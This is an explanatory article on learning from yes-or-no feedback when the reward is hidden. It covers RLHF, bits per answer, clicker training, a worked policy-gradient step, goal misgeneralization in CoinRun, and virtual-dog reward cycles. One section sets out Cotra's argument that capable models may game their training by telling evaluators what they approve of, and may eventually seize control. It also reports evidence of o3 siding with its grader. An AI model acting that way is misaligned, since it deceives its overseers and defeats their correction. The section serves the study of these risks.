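# Learning from yes-or-no human feedback when the reward function is hidden

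## Target behaviour, hidden reward and yes-or-no feedback

In learning from yes-or-no human feedback, a trainer watches a learner's attempts and approves or disapproves of each one. The learner may be another person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The trainer wants a certain behaviour but neither demonstrates it nor writes down a rule for it, so the learner has to work it out from the feedback. Computer scientists treat this as part of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. When the rewards come from people's judgements, they call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls RLHF the predominant method for aligning large language models, which means bringing their behaviour into line with what people want.

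In a small example, a room contains 16 chairs in a row. The trainer has chair 11 in mind and wants the learner to sit on it. The learner may sit on any chair, and then hears "yes" or "no".

A *policy* is the rule by which a learner chooses what to do in each situation. It can be a fixed choice, such as "always chair 3", or a set of probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it in general as a mapping from situations to probabilities of actions. At the start the learner has no reason to prefer any chair, so its policy might give each a probability of 1/16. The *target behaviour* is the policy the trainer wants the learner to end up with, here chair 11 every time. The target has to be a whole policy because the right action often depends on the situation. If the trainer wants chair 11 when the lamp is on and chair 2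 when it is off, that is one of 16 × 16 = 256 possible targets. With ten situations there are over a trillion.

A *reward function* gives each action or outcome a number for how good it is. The simplest one for the room gives chair 11 a 1 and every other chair a 0. The trainer need not think in numbers, because the function is an outsider's description of her judgements. Several functions fit those judgements. Giving chair 11 a 10 and every other chair a 3 leads to the same chair, and so does a score that falls with distance from chair 11. The learner can reach the chair without finding out which function is right. The reward is *hidden* because the learner cannot see the function and knows it only through the feedback.

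*Binary feedback* on one attempt is an answer with two possible values. Kaufmann and colleagues classify this as "critique". A *comparison* is a binary answer about two attempts. For example, the learner tries chair 8, then chair 9, and the trainer says which was better. If chairs nearer the right one seem better to her, the answer "the second" rules out chairs 1 to 8. If all wrong chairs seem equally wrong, the comparison is usually useless, since there is a 7 in 8 chance that neither chair is the right one. "Binary feedback" can also refer to comparisons. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses "binary human feedback" to mean a comparison of two stretches of robot behaviour, labelled 1 if the annotator prefers the first and 0 otherwise.

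### Four things "hidden" can mean

In the room, only the trainer knows the rule. The learner hears every answer and knows what "yes" means, so the hidden rule is the only obstacle. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the formal version, in which a program puts queries to an "oracle", in practice a person, and the replies give hints about a reward that the program never observes.

The training method can hide the reward in a second way. People answer slowly and programs make a great many attempts, so developers often collect a limited set of human judgements and train another program, the *reward model*, to predict them. If the judgements are comparisons, this training relies on a probability model of how people choose. The learner then practises against the reward model, which puts the trainer's own opinion one step further away. Suppose chair 11 stands near the window and the reward model has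 learned to predict her approval from nearness to the window. The learner will drift towards the window whether or not she cares about it.

A learner may also receive every answer without knowing which ones mean yes. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) formalises this problem. Each action produces a yes-or-no reward that the learner never sees, along with a signal that carries information about that reward. One of the paper's examples is a smart speaker that has to learn how a particular user shows pleasure or annoyance.

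Suppose a trainer says "blick" when the learner sits in chair 11 and "dax" for the other 15 chairs. Either "blick" means yes and only chair 11 is right, or "dax" means yes and the other 15 are right. More trials can't show which, because the trainer would say the same words in both cases. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows that every such problem has a mirror image with the same signals and the opposite rewards, so the learner needs outside knowledge to choose between them. If it knows that most chairs are wrong, the more common word must mean "no". This doesn't work with only two chairs, because a random choice is right half the time. Human teachers make the problem harder by using more than two signals. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes work in which a teacher's symbol might mean "correct"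 or "incorrect", name an action, or be a silence.

The picture of a teacher and a pupil obscures the fourth sense most. In much language-model training, the running model never receives an answer. It writes a response, something scores the response, and a training program then adjusts the model's *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how likely it is to write each next piece of text. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which the probability of each piece of text depends only on the question and what the model has already written. The reward is outside that probability and multiplies the change to the weights. A person who hears "no" on chair 3 can rule out that chair before getting up. The model can't think about the answer in this way, because the answer only changes how likely it is to write the same thing again.

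Several of these can apply at once. When a company trains a chatbot on users' thumbs up and thumbs down through a reward model, the standard is in the users' heads, the reward model predicts ratings in their place, and the chatbot receives neither the users' ratings nor the predictions as input.

### How much one answer tells the learner

In information theory, a reliable yes-or-no answer provides one bit when "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. Picking one chair out of 16 takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so a learner free to ask any yes-or-no question can identify it with four answers. The answer to "Is it among chairs 1 to 8?" leaves 8 chairs, and the answers to three more such questions leave 4, then 2, then 1.

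But the learner can only sit. Each attempt amounts to the question "is it this one?", and a "no" rules out one chair. The right chair is equally likely to come first, second or sixteenth in whatever order the learner tries them, so the average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + 16) / 16 = 136 / 16 = 8.5.

A learner that works out the last chair by elimination, after 15 noes, lowers this average to 8.4 tries. Halving takes 4, so the difference is bearable. With 1,024 chairs, it would be about 512 tries against 10. The 8.4 figure also assumes that the learner remembers its misses. If it forgets them and picks at random every time, it needs 16 tries on average.

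The reason is that a "no" was nearly certain anyway. An answer that had probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. On the first try "no" has probability 15/16 and carries log₂(16/15) = 0.09 bits, while a "yes" would carry all 4. The average is

15/16 × 0.093 + 1/16 × 4 = 0.34 bits.

*Using Information Entropy To Make Choices / Choose Experiments* (2025) illustrates the same case with a hunt for a submarine on a 4 × 4 grid. Each miss gives a fraction of the 4 bits needed to locate it, and the hit gives the rest. Eight misses in a row give only 1 bit in total, because they cut the 16 possible positions to 8.

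Now let the trainer make mistakes. Say that 20% of her answers are wrong, at random, and that the learner is back to asking halving questions. After hearing an answer, the learner still has this much doubt about the true one:

0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.464 + 0.258 = 0.722 bits.

The answer therefore provides 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. At that rate, getting 4 bits takes at least 4 / 0.278 ≈ 14 answers. A learner that asks each of the four questions once and trusts the answers finds the right chair only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time.

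Errors do more harm when the learner tries one chair at a time. On the first try, the chance of a true "yes" is 1/16 × 0.8 = 0.05 and the chance of a false one is 15/16 × 0.2 = 0.19, so nearly four out of five first-try yeses are wrong.

Rarity is costly even with a perfect trainer. If only 1% of attempts earn a "yes", the average answer carries

0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0664 + 0.0144 ≈ 0.08 bits,

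and most of that comes from the occasional success. Animal trainers get round this by shaping, approving rough steps towards the behaviour so that "yes" is not so rare.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Morris and colleagues estimate the useful information from *k* attempts at one question as *k* times the average information from a single answer, so a right-or-wrong reward gives at most *k* bits. Four attempts at a question can yield 4 bits if the model gets it right half the time, but only about 0.3 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of how few weights training needs to change, adds up the information in whole training runs this way. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, giving at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the figure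 is 5.3 million bits.

Such totals look far too small for what the training achieves. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this puzzle, noting that models often go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. The essay's explanation, which it labels as speculative, is that the few bits are all about success at the task, and that a model already trained on huge amounts of text has little left to learn. This seems right, though incomplete. Someone who already knows the answer is chair 11 or chair 12 needs only one more bit. The essay also acknowledges that nobody could teach a model language from scratch this way, because that would take far too many bits.

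### Demonstrations and programmed scores

The trainer could instead sit on chair 11, and that one demonstration would give all 4 bits, compared with 0.34 bits from the feedback on a first try. The gap is much wider for text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model learning to imitate writing can gain up to 16 bits from a single token (a word or piece of a word) early in training, but only a few bits once it predicts text well. A right-or-wrong verdict gives at most one bit for an entire response.

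A demonstration does not show which of its parts matter. The trainer sat on chair 11, but she also crossed the room slowly and folded her arms. Morris and colleagues argue that a model trained on demonstrations has to learn all of these details, while right-or-wrong rewards indicate which ones go with success. They tested this by adjusting only 13 numbers in a model with about 7.6 billion. The model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91% with rewards and to 83% with demonstrations. The comparison is imperfect because the model did not write the demonstrations, and they note that training it on its own outputs might give different results.

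Trainers also need less skill at a task to give feedback than to demonstrate it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who cannot perform like a professional athlete but can still tell the athlete something useful. Learners that copy demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator.

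In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward as a program. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simple grid world in which the learner loses a point for every time step and gains one for reaching the goal. The learner often has no access to this program either and receives only the rewards it produces. But the program applies the same rule every time and takes almost no computation to run, so the learner can make millions of attempts. A person's answers are few and late, and some are wrong. Even so, using a person is attractive because nobody has to write the rule down. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what a suitable reward function would be for a robot helping around the house, and it is hard to know how to start writing one.

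A program can also give yes-or-no answers, as when software checks the final answer to a sum. Each answer still carries at most one bit of information, but the rule for judging is written in code rather than held in a person's mind.

### Credit assignment

So far the trainer has judged one act at a time. Suppose she now wants the learner to sit on three particular chairs in order, and answers only after the third. A "no" doesn't reveal which chairs were wrong. With 16 chairs there are 16³ = 4,096 possible sequences, so trying them one by one takes about 2,048 attempts on average. If she answered after each chair, the learner would need about 26 sittings on average (3 × 8.5).

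*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier action a piece of feedback is about. Human trainers make this harder because, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out, people always respond to an action after a delay, and their response may refer to one moment or to a whole sequence. If the learner tries chair 11 and has moved on to chair 12 by the time the trainer says "yes", it credits chair 12.

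Trainers can answer more often, but this takes more effort. Kaufmann and colleagues note that judgements of single steps are the easiest to learn from but tedious to give, while judging a whole episode gives the trainer more context but leaves the learner to work out which steps mattered. Judging segments of an episode is a compromise. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies learning from one yes-or-no answer per segment, and proves a bound in which the part due to learning the reward grows exponentially with segment length. Dividing an episode into more segments therefore speeds up learning when the reward is the hard part to learn, but it also gives trainers more segments to judge.

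Language-model training often doesn't identify which parts of a response contributed to the reward. In the formula that Morris and colleagues use, the same reward multiplies the update for every token, including the irrelevant ones. Over many attempts, features associated with success keep getting pushed in the same direction, while the effects of other features tend to cancel out.

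## A clicker game with a human learner, compared with one step of machine training

In clicker training, a trainer uses the sound of a small noisemaker to mark the moment when an animal does something right. In the Training Game, an exercise that animal trainers play with one another, a person takes the learner's place and has to find out what the other players want, with little to go on except clicks. Karen Pryor, who founded a company that teaches clicker training, gives the rules in *The Training Game*.

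In a class, people play in groups of six to eight. One person, the Animal, goes out of earshot while the others choose a Trainer and a behaviour, such as turning in a circle, pouring water or switching on a light. The behaviour has to be easy, visible to everyone and polite, and it can't involve touching other people. The Animal then comes back and starts doing things, and the Trainer clicks when the Animal does something worth encouraging. After each click, the Animal has to return to the Trainer and collect an imaginary treat. Nobody may talk, but the group may cheer, groan, laugh and applaud, so in practice the Animal also gets feedback from the group. Once the Animal performs the behaviour, he becomes the next Trainer. A group usually needs 60 to 90 minutes for everyone to play both parts.

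The imaginary treat is useful because it makes the Animal walk back. Without that walk, an Animal may stand in one spot and try to think, which leaves the Trainer with nothing to click.

If the target is to touch the light switch, the Trainer teaches it by shaping. She first clicks when the Animal turns towards the wall with the switch. Once he does that reliably, she stops clicking for it and waits for a step in that direction, then for a raised hand, then for a touch on the switch. A click means something like "closer than before", so a movement that earned one a minute ago may no longer do so.

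Sometimes the Animal gives up or keeps repeating one useless action. Pryor advises the Trainer to click generously at this point, because reinforcing the wrong behaviour is better than reinforcing nothing. The Trainer can also teach something else for a while before returning to the original target, or use a prompt, such as dropping a key ring to get the Animal to bend down.

One variant delays the click by passing the signal along three people holding hands. The Trainer, at one end, rewards the Animal by squeezing her neighbour's hand, the neighbour squeezes the third person's hand, and the third person clicks. Pryor tells players to watch what goes wrong. A late click, like the late "yes" to chair 11, can reward the wrong movement.

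### Skinner's bowling pigeon

Shaping by hand goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who was doing secret wartime research in Minneapolis on pigeons that could steer guidance systems. Pryor writes in *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping* that Skinner and his students decided to teach a pigeon to bowl while they were waiting for government approval. Automatic feeders had until then delivered the rewards in his laboratory, but Skinner detached the feeder's switch and worked it himself. He rewarded the pigeon first for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking harder. The bird was soon knocking the ball all over the compartment.

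That was in 1943. In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the psychologist Gail Peterson points out that Skinner had described the technique before he used it. A 1937 paper gave the impression that he had trained rats this way, but some 40 years later he admitted that he hadn't. His 1951 article "How to Teach Animals" was the first in print to use the word "shaping" and the first to describe a clicker. It also explained how to teach a dog to dance, though he had probably never tried it.

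A writer for *LOOK* magazine tested Skinner by bringing him a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asking him to make her run up the wall. Skinner put horizontal stripes on the wall to judge how high her head rose. He used the photographer's flash in place of a click and followed it with meat. Within twenty minutes Agnes was running up the wall.

Peterson thinks Skinner was lucky in two ways. Dalmatians jump a lot anyway, so he had plenty of jumps to reward. And the photographs suggest that the stripes, which he meant only to guide his own eye, had become targets for the dog. If so, Agnes may have learned to jump at the highest stripe, although Skinner was rewarding height. Either way, she would have made the same jumps on that wall.

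### What a human player brings

Agnes worked for beef. A human player works for imaginary treats, because he knows before the game starts that a click means yes.

He also remembers earlier clicks. If turning left earned two clicks and turning right earned none, he can compare those results several minutes later. He can also guess what the group has in mind. He knows from the rules that it is something simple and polite, and people would think of only a limited number of things to ask for in a classroom. One click beside the light switch may be enough to suggest the whole behaviour.

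Then he can test the guess. If he can't tell whether the group wants the switch or the picture next to it, he can touch the picture to find out, even if he expects silence. Shaping makes such tests much more informative than trying the 16 chairs one at a time, because if the Trainer clicks for getting closer, walking to one side of the room can rule out everything on the other side.

But people don't learn everything this way. In another variant of the game, the Trainer rewards the behaviour only after giving a cue, such as a cough or a pull on the ear. Pryor reports that players learn to wait for the cue and respond to it at once. They can usually name the behaviour when asked afterwards, but may have no idea what the cue was. This is a trainer's observation, without counts to support it. If it is right, clicks can change what a person does without the person forming any theory about them,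 which is much closer to how a machine learns.

### One step of a policy gradient

A *policy gradient* is a training method that makes an action more likely if it scored above some standard and less likely if it scored below it.

In this example, a program can choose among four actions, A to D. It stores one number per action, called the action's *preference*. It turns preferences into probabilities with *softmax*, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each preference and divides each result by the sum of all four. All four preferences start at 0, so each action starts with a probability of 0.25.

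The program draws an action at random with these probabilities. Suppose it draws A. The trainer answers "yes", which counts as a reward of 1, or "no", which counts as 0. The program then subtracts a *baseline*, the score it compares attempts against, from the reward. In lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, the baseline is the average of the rewards so far. Here it is 0.25, the average reward the program would get if one of the four actions were right and it kept choosing at random. The difference estimates the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the learner does on average. It is 0.75 after a "yes" and −0.25 after a "no".

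The rule for changing the preferences has one form for the action tried and another for the rest. *Gradient Bandit*, a programming notebook based on the 2018 textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, writes them out separately:

- action tried: add learning rate × (reward − baseline) × (1 − its probability)
- every other action: subtract learning rate × (reward − baseline) × its probability

The *learning rate* sets the size of the step, and here it is 1. After a "yes", A's preference becomes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and each of the others becomes −0.75 × 0.25 = −0.1875. After a "no", A's preference becomes −0.25 × 0.75 = −0.1875, and each of the others becomes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Softmax then gives the new probabilities:

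| Answer | *e* to the preference of A | *e* to the preference of each other action | New probability of A | New probability of each other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.755 | 0.829 | 1.755 / (1.755 + 3 × 0.829) = 0.414 | 0.195 |
| No | 0.829 | 1.064 | 0.829 / (0.829 + 3 × 1.064) = 0.206 | 0.265 |

The "yes" moves A's probability by 0.16, while the "no" moves it by only 0.04 because three of the four actions are wrong, so a "no" is the usual result and the baseline already accounts for it. If the program tries A again and gets a second "yes", A's probability rises to 0.56, or to only 0.53 if the baseline has meanwhile risen to 0.41 to match the program's new average.

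Suppose that D would also have earned a "yes", and that the trainer would have liked it even better than A. When A succeeds, D's probability falls from 0.25 to 0.195, although nobody has judged D. When A fails, D's probability rises, but B's and C's rise by the same amount. Feedback can single out D only when the program tries it, so an action that the program never tries is never reinforced, however good it is.

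Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so every action has some chance of coming up. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a learner of this simple kind will not keep choosing one action forever, and that with any constant learning rate it converges on the best action with probability 1 as the number of attempts goes to infinity. But training runs are finite, and an action with a probability of one in a million has a 99.9% chance of never coming up in 1,000 attempts.

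### The game and the step compared

A person is given the same four actions and told that exactly one is right. After a "no" to A, he drops it and chooses among the other three, while the program still has a 21% chance of trying A on its next turn. After a "yes", he does A every time from then on, while the program does it 41% of the time. A higher learning rate would make the program learn faster, but a mistaken "yes" would then do more damage.

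The program also keeps no record of its attempts or the feedback on them. It stores four preferences and a baseline, and many different histories could have led to the same numbers. A player who suddenly suspects that the clicks were all for his left hand can check this against the earlier clicks he remembers, but the program can't. It also can't choose an action to test a guess, because it draws its actions at random.

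A late answer, however, does not harm machine training. In the hand-squeezing variant, the player associates the click with whatever he is doing when he hears it. But a training program can store each attempt with its reward, so a trainer could answer the next day and the right attempt would still get the credit. This only works for whole attempts and doesn't solve the credit assignment problem within a long one.

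Pryor's advice to reinforce something has a close counterpart in the arithmetic. If the baseline is the program's average reward so far and every attempt has failed, the baseline is 0. Another "no" then gives an advantage of 0 − 0 = 0, so the program's preferences don't change until an attempt earns a "yes".

A "yes" for the wrong action helps only if that action has something in common with the right one. If the learner has a separate preference for each of four actions, shaping would backfire, because approving A as a rough step towards D makes D less likely. A neural network uses the same weights to produce many different actions, so rewarding a step towards the switch can also make reaching for it more likely.

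The formula also counts every "yes" as a score of 1. A player takes it as a message from people who are trying to help him, and people who train virtual dogs do often use rewards this way. The player also hears the click, whereas the program, like a language model in training, never receives the "yes" or "no" as input.

### Whether a model gets its reward

Sam Ringer (2022) bases an argument on this last difference in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, and presents it as a clearer wording of one by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Ringer argues that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the score never reaches the model. It only guides *gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps. If the model were conscious, it would wake up with no memories, do some things, pass out, and wake up again with no memories and a slightly altered mind. Ringer therefore rejects the common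 comparison with a dog that gets a biscuit when it sits, likes biscuits, and learns over time how to get more of them.

Ringer replaces the biscuit with selective breeding. Someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the ones that don't. After enough generations, a dog will sit on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. In this analogy, reward is a way of selecting parameters (the model's weights), and the model has no incentive to do anything.

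Turner emphasises what was happening inside the model just before the reward. Suppose a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin. It was recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin, so training strengthens those processes. Training could strengthen an interest in reward itself only if that interest was already active.

One reader of Ringer's essay objected that the breeding picture describes *genetic algorithms*, which copy the most successful candidates with random changes. Gradient descent uses information about how a model produces its output, while a breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting. The reader proposed a different picture, in which someone watches one dog's brain as it responds to the command to sit, alters the brain in a way that should make sitting more likely, erases the dog's memories and gives the command again.

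This correction is fair, because in the worked step the program calculates how each preference affects the chance of action A and adjusts each one accordingly, which no breeder could do. But the program has no information about why the trainer said "yes". The dog with the altered brain doesn't get a biscuit either, so Ringer's main point still holds.

The argument has other limits. A comment on Ringer's essay notes that a designer could feed the reward to the model as an input, although common methods don't. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern disputes Turner's view, holding that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. A program that plans ahead by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward is an obvious candidate, but the four-action learner doesn't search or plan.

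Ringer distinguishes two ways that deception can arise from training on human feedback. A trainer may mistakenly approve a misleading answer, and training then makes such answers more likely, even if the model has no motive to deceive. Training may also produce a model with a goal of its own that usually coincides with approval, and the model may then deceive people to achieve that goal. Anyone who starts from "models want reward" has assumed the second case without explaining how the model acquired its goal.

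### The agent that went right

Ringer's main example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. The only reward was 10, given for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program generally ignored it and carried on to the end, still dodging the obstacles competently.

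This can be hard to see from scores alone. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023), trained on 100,000 levels, still got the coin in 59% of levels, but an agent that just made random rightward moves got it in 55.5%, since the coin is often on the way. The trained agent ran past coins and ended up jumping against the right-hand wall.

Ringer was confused at first because the model had seemed to want the coin and then seemed to want something else. The result is less puzzling on the selection view. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same rewards in training, so the rewards selected for both. Agnes may have been in the same position with her stripes. CoinRun's rewards came from the game's code, but a person saying "yes" at each coin would have produced the same numbers and the same ambiguity.

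A human player could have been fooled too, though he would probably have guessed that the coin was the goal, because coins in games are usually worth having. To be sure, he would need a level where the coin was somewhere else, and such levels also help the program. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the program's behaviour in the test. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with them spread over only the last fifth of each level.

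Sometimes it isn't even clear what the right lesson would have been. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards fit "yellow thing" and "diagonal line" equally well.

### Cotra's argument that capable models will learn how they are scored

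The CoinRun agent failed to work out what the reward was for, but Ajeya Cotra worries about models that work it out very well. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), she imagines a company training a model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. After that, it is trained by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with much of the reward coming from human judgements. Cotra assumes that this works well enough for Alex to do scientific research by itself. She argues that a model that capable would understand that it is a model in training and would know a lot about the psychology of the people who judge it, which she calls *situational awareness*.

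Those people make systematic mistakes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by lying about it, or at least softening it, than by telling the truth. In cases like this, telling evaluators what they will approve of scores higher than honesty, and in all other cases it can score just as well. So training favours a policy that tracks the evaluators' approval and departs from what they intend whenever doing so earns more reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", and the similarity to the name of Pryor's exercise is a coincidence.

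The obvious remedies change which lies score well but don't remove the incentive to lie. More careful evaluators still have blind spots, and penalising the lies they catch lowers the score only of lies that people can catch. Honesty would have to score best in every training situation just to match a policy of lying whenever that scores better. Cotra also argues that a powerful enough model trained this way would probably seize control from people unless developers took specific measures to prevent it.

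None of this requires the model to receive its reward. In a footnote, Cotra explains that "incentivized" means only that Alex would be rewarded more for this behaviour than for the alternatives. Separately, she thinks training would produce the behaviour. She and Ringer both accept that training favours policies that score well, so they disagree only about which of those policies it is likely to produce. Ringer had been certain that models would play the training game, but came to think that they might, and only if training first made them pursue goals.

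Cotra has two reasons for expecting it. When tasks vary widely, separate habits for each kind of task work badly on unfamiliar ones, and a general policy of working out what will score well does better. The essay's *Appendices* add that Alex would have read a great deal about reinforcement learning before its first reward, so it might already understand reward well and could settle on maximising it almost at once. This is a strong reply to Turner, since an interest in reward could be present early enough for training to strengthen it. Turner has since accepted that pretraining on text makes this more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to happen spontaneously.

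The CoinRun result doesn't decide between them, because "go right" scored as well as "go to the coin" in training, whereas Cotra's argument is about cases where honesty scores worse. The closest evidence in Langosco and colleagues is mixed. The 2% result suggests that a small share of cases in which two policies score differently can be enough to change which one the agent learns. But in a maze where the goal was always near the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner even when the researchers varied the goal's position enough to make the corner an imperfect guide. It switched only when they spread the goal over quite a large area.

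Cotra says she would have less reason to expect training to find the best-scoring policy if researchers correctly predicted, in many cases, that a model would learn something else. For example, they might reward a model that can recognise red for approaching red things, and predict in advance that it would approach purple ones instead. In 2022 she thought models were too weak for her to learn much from experiments about the training game itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) now provides some direct evidence, which tends to support her view. It found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in its reinforcement learning sided more with what they believed the grader rewarded.

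## People training virtual dogs with rewards and punishments

Ringer rejects a comparison with a dog that sits because it likes biscuits and has learned how to get more of them. A dog could also take the biscuit as a sign that sitting was the right thing to do. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) investigated which of these two ways of learning people assume when they reward and punish a dog.

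The paper states two hypotheses about how people use feedback. If they use it as *reinforcement*, they expect the learner to collect as much reward as it can, so they need to make the target behaviour earn the most. If they use it as *communication*, a reward is a sign that an action was correct and a punishment is a sign that it was wrong. For example, a child who gets sweets for using the toilet might conclude that the toilet is a good source of sweets, or that using it must be right, since his parents gave him sweets for it.

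Nobody can tell the hypotheses apart from a single act, because a dog that wants biscuits and a dog that wants to be right will both sit, and both would settle on chair 11. The two dogs behave differently when a task has several steps and they can go back and repeat some of them.

### A formula for each learner

The reward-maximising learner treats feedback as a quantity, here a number *f* between −1 and 1. It gives each action *a* in each situation *s* a value:

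*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *f*ₜ + the largest expected total of (*γf*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*f*ₜ₊₂ + …)

The first term is the feedback for the action itself. The rest is the feedback the learner could get afterwards by acting as well as possible. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later feedback count for less, so with *γ* = 0.9 a biscuit one step away is worth 0.9 of a biscuit now. In every situation, the learner picks the action with the highest *Q*.

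The sign-reading learner, which the paper calls "action-signaling", treats feedback as evidence about the target policy, *π*\*. It starts with a probability for each policy that the trainer might want, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*π*\* | history) ∝ *P*(*π*\*) × *P*(*f*₁ | *s*₁, *a*₁, *π*\*) × *P*(*f*₂ | *s*₂, *a*₂, *π*\*) × …

Each factor after the first is the probability of that piece of feedback if *π*\* were the target. The learner then adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend each action and picks the action with the highest total.

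In the experiments with this learner, Ho and colleagues set the likelihood of feedback *f* to 1/(1 + *e*^(−2*f*)) for a correct action and 1/(1 + *e*^(2*f*)) for a wrong one. For a biscuit (*f* = 1), the likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose the dog can go up or right and considers each equally likely to be correct. One biscuit for going up raises the probability that "up" is correct from 0.50 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. Feedback of 0 is equally likely for correct and wrong actions, so it changes nothing, although other learners do treat a lack of feedback as evidence. Further biscuits make this learner more certain, but it doesn't try to earn them.

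If *γ* is 0, the reward-maximising learner considers only the feedback for its next action, and the two learners have the same goals. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), an earlier report on some of the same experiments, Ho, Littman and colleagues point out that the two can differ only when the reward-maximising learner also considers later feedback.

### A loop that pays better than going home

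The dog moves around a grid of nine tiles. It starts at the bottom left, and the trainer wants it to follow the path to the house without stepping in the garden.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | path | path | house |
| Middle | path | garden | garden |
| Bottom | start | garden | garden |

The target behaviour is up, up, right, right. Entering the house ends the day, and with it the dog's chance of further rewards.

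A trainer might give +1 for every correct action and −1 for every wrong one, counting a step out of the garden as correct. Suppose the dog goes up, up, right, down, down, left. The first three steps follow the path and earn +3. The two steps down are in the garden and earn −2. The step left takes the dog out of the garden and earns +1. The dog is back where it started with a total reward of +2, and it can repeat the loop.

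This is a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of actions that returns the learner to an earlier situation with a net gain. With *γ* = 0.9, going straight home is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44.

One lap of the loop is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.73 − 0.66 + 0.59 = 1.92.

Each lap counts 0.9⁶ = 0.53 times as much as the one before, so going round for ever is worth 1.92 / (1 − 0.53) = 4.09. The reward-maximising dog therefore never goes home. Even if it knew the day would end after ten steps, it would do one lap first and earn 6 instead of 4. The sign-reading dog learns from the same feedback that up, up, right, right is correct, so it goes home.

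Ho and colleagues also prove a general result. If fixed feedback contains a loop worth more to a reward-maximising learner than the target behaviour, that feedback can't teach it the target behaviour. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a learner that ends up with the most valuable behaviour won't end up with a less valuable one. The theorem is still useful because it turns a question about what trainers intend into one about the numbers they give. A trainer who thinks of feedback as reinforcement should avoid such loops, or at least remove them when the dog starts repeating them. She could reward only the arrival at the house, or punish entering the garden more heavily. Pryor's Trainer instead stops clicking for a step once the Animal does it reliably.

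### Judging one step at a time

In Experiment 1a, 40 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs judged 24 dogs of different colours, each taking one step. Together, the steps covered every possible move on the grid. After each step, the participant set a slider marked from left to right with a mild electric shock, scolding, doing nothing, praise and a few treats. The researchers coded these points as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and told participants to treat the scale as balanced. A technical error removed one person's data.

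The average participant's feedback over the six steps of the loop totaled +1.20 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61). This is less than the imaginary trainer's +2, but still a net reward.

Such a sum assumes that one praise cancels one scolding, which may not be true for a dog. The researchers therefore asked each participant what a dog would prefer. Of the 39, 35 thought it would prefer four praises and two scoldings to nothing. The six-step loop gives that combination if the trainer uses only praise and scolding. Participants were evenly split on whether one biscuit makes up for one shock. The researchers used each participant's answers to judge loops through the garden, and counted a walk back and forth on the path only if both steps earned a reward. On this basis, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that was net positive by their own standards.

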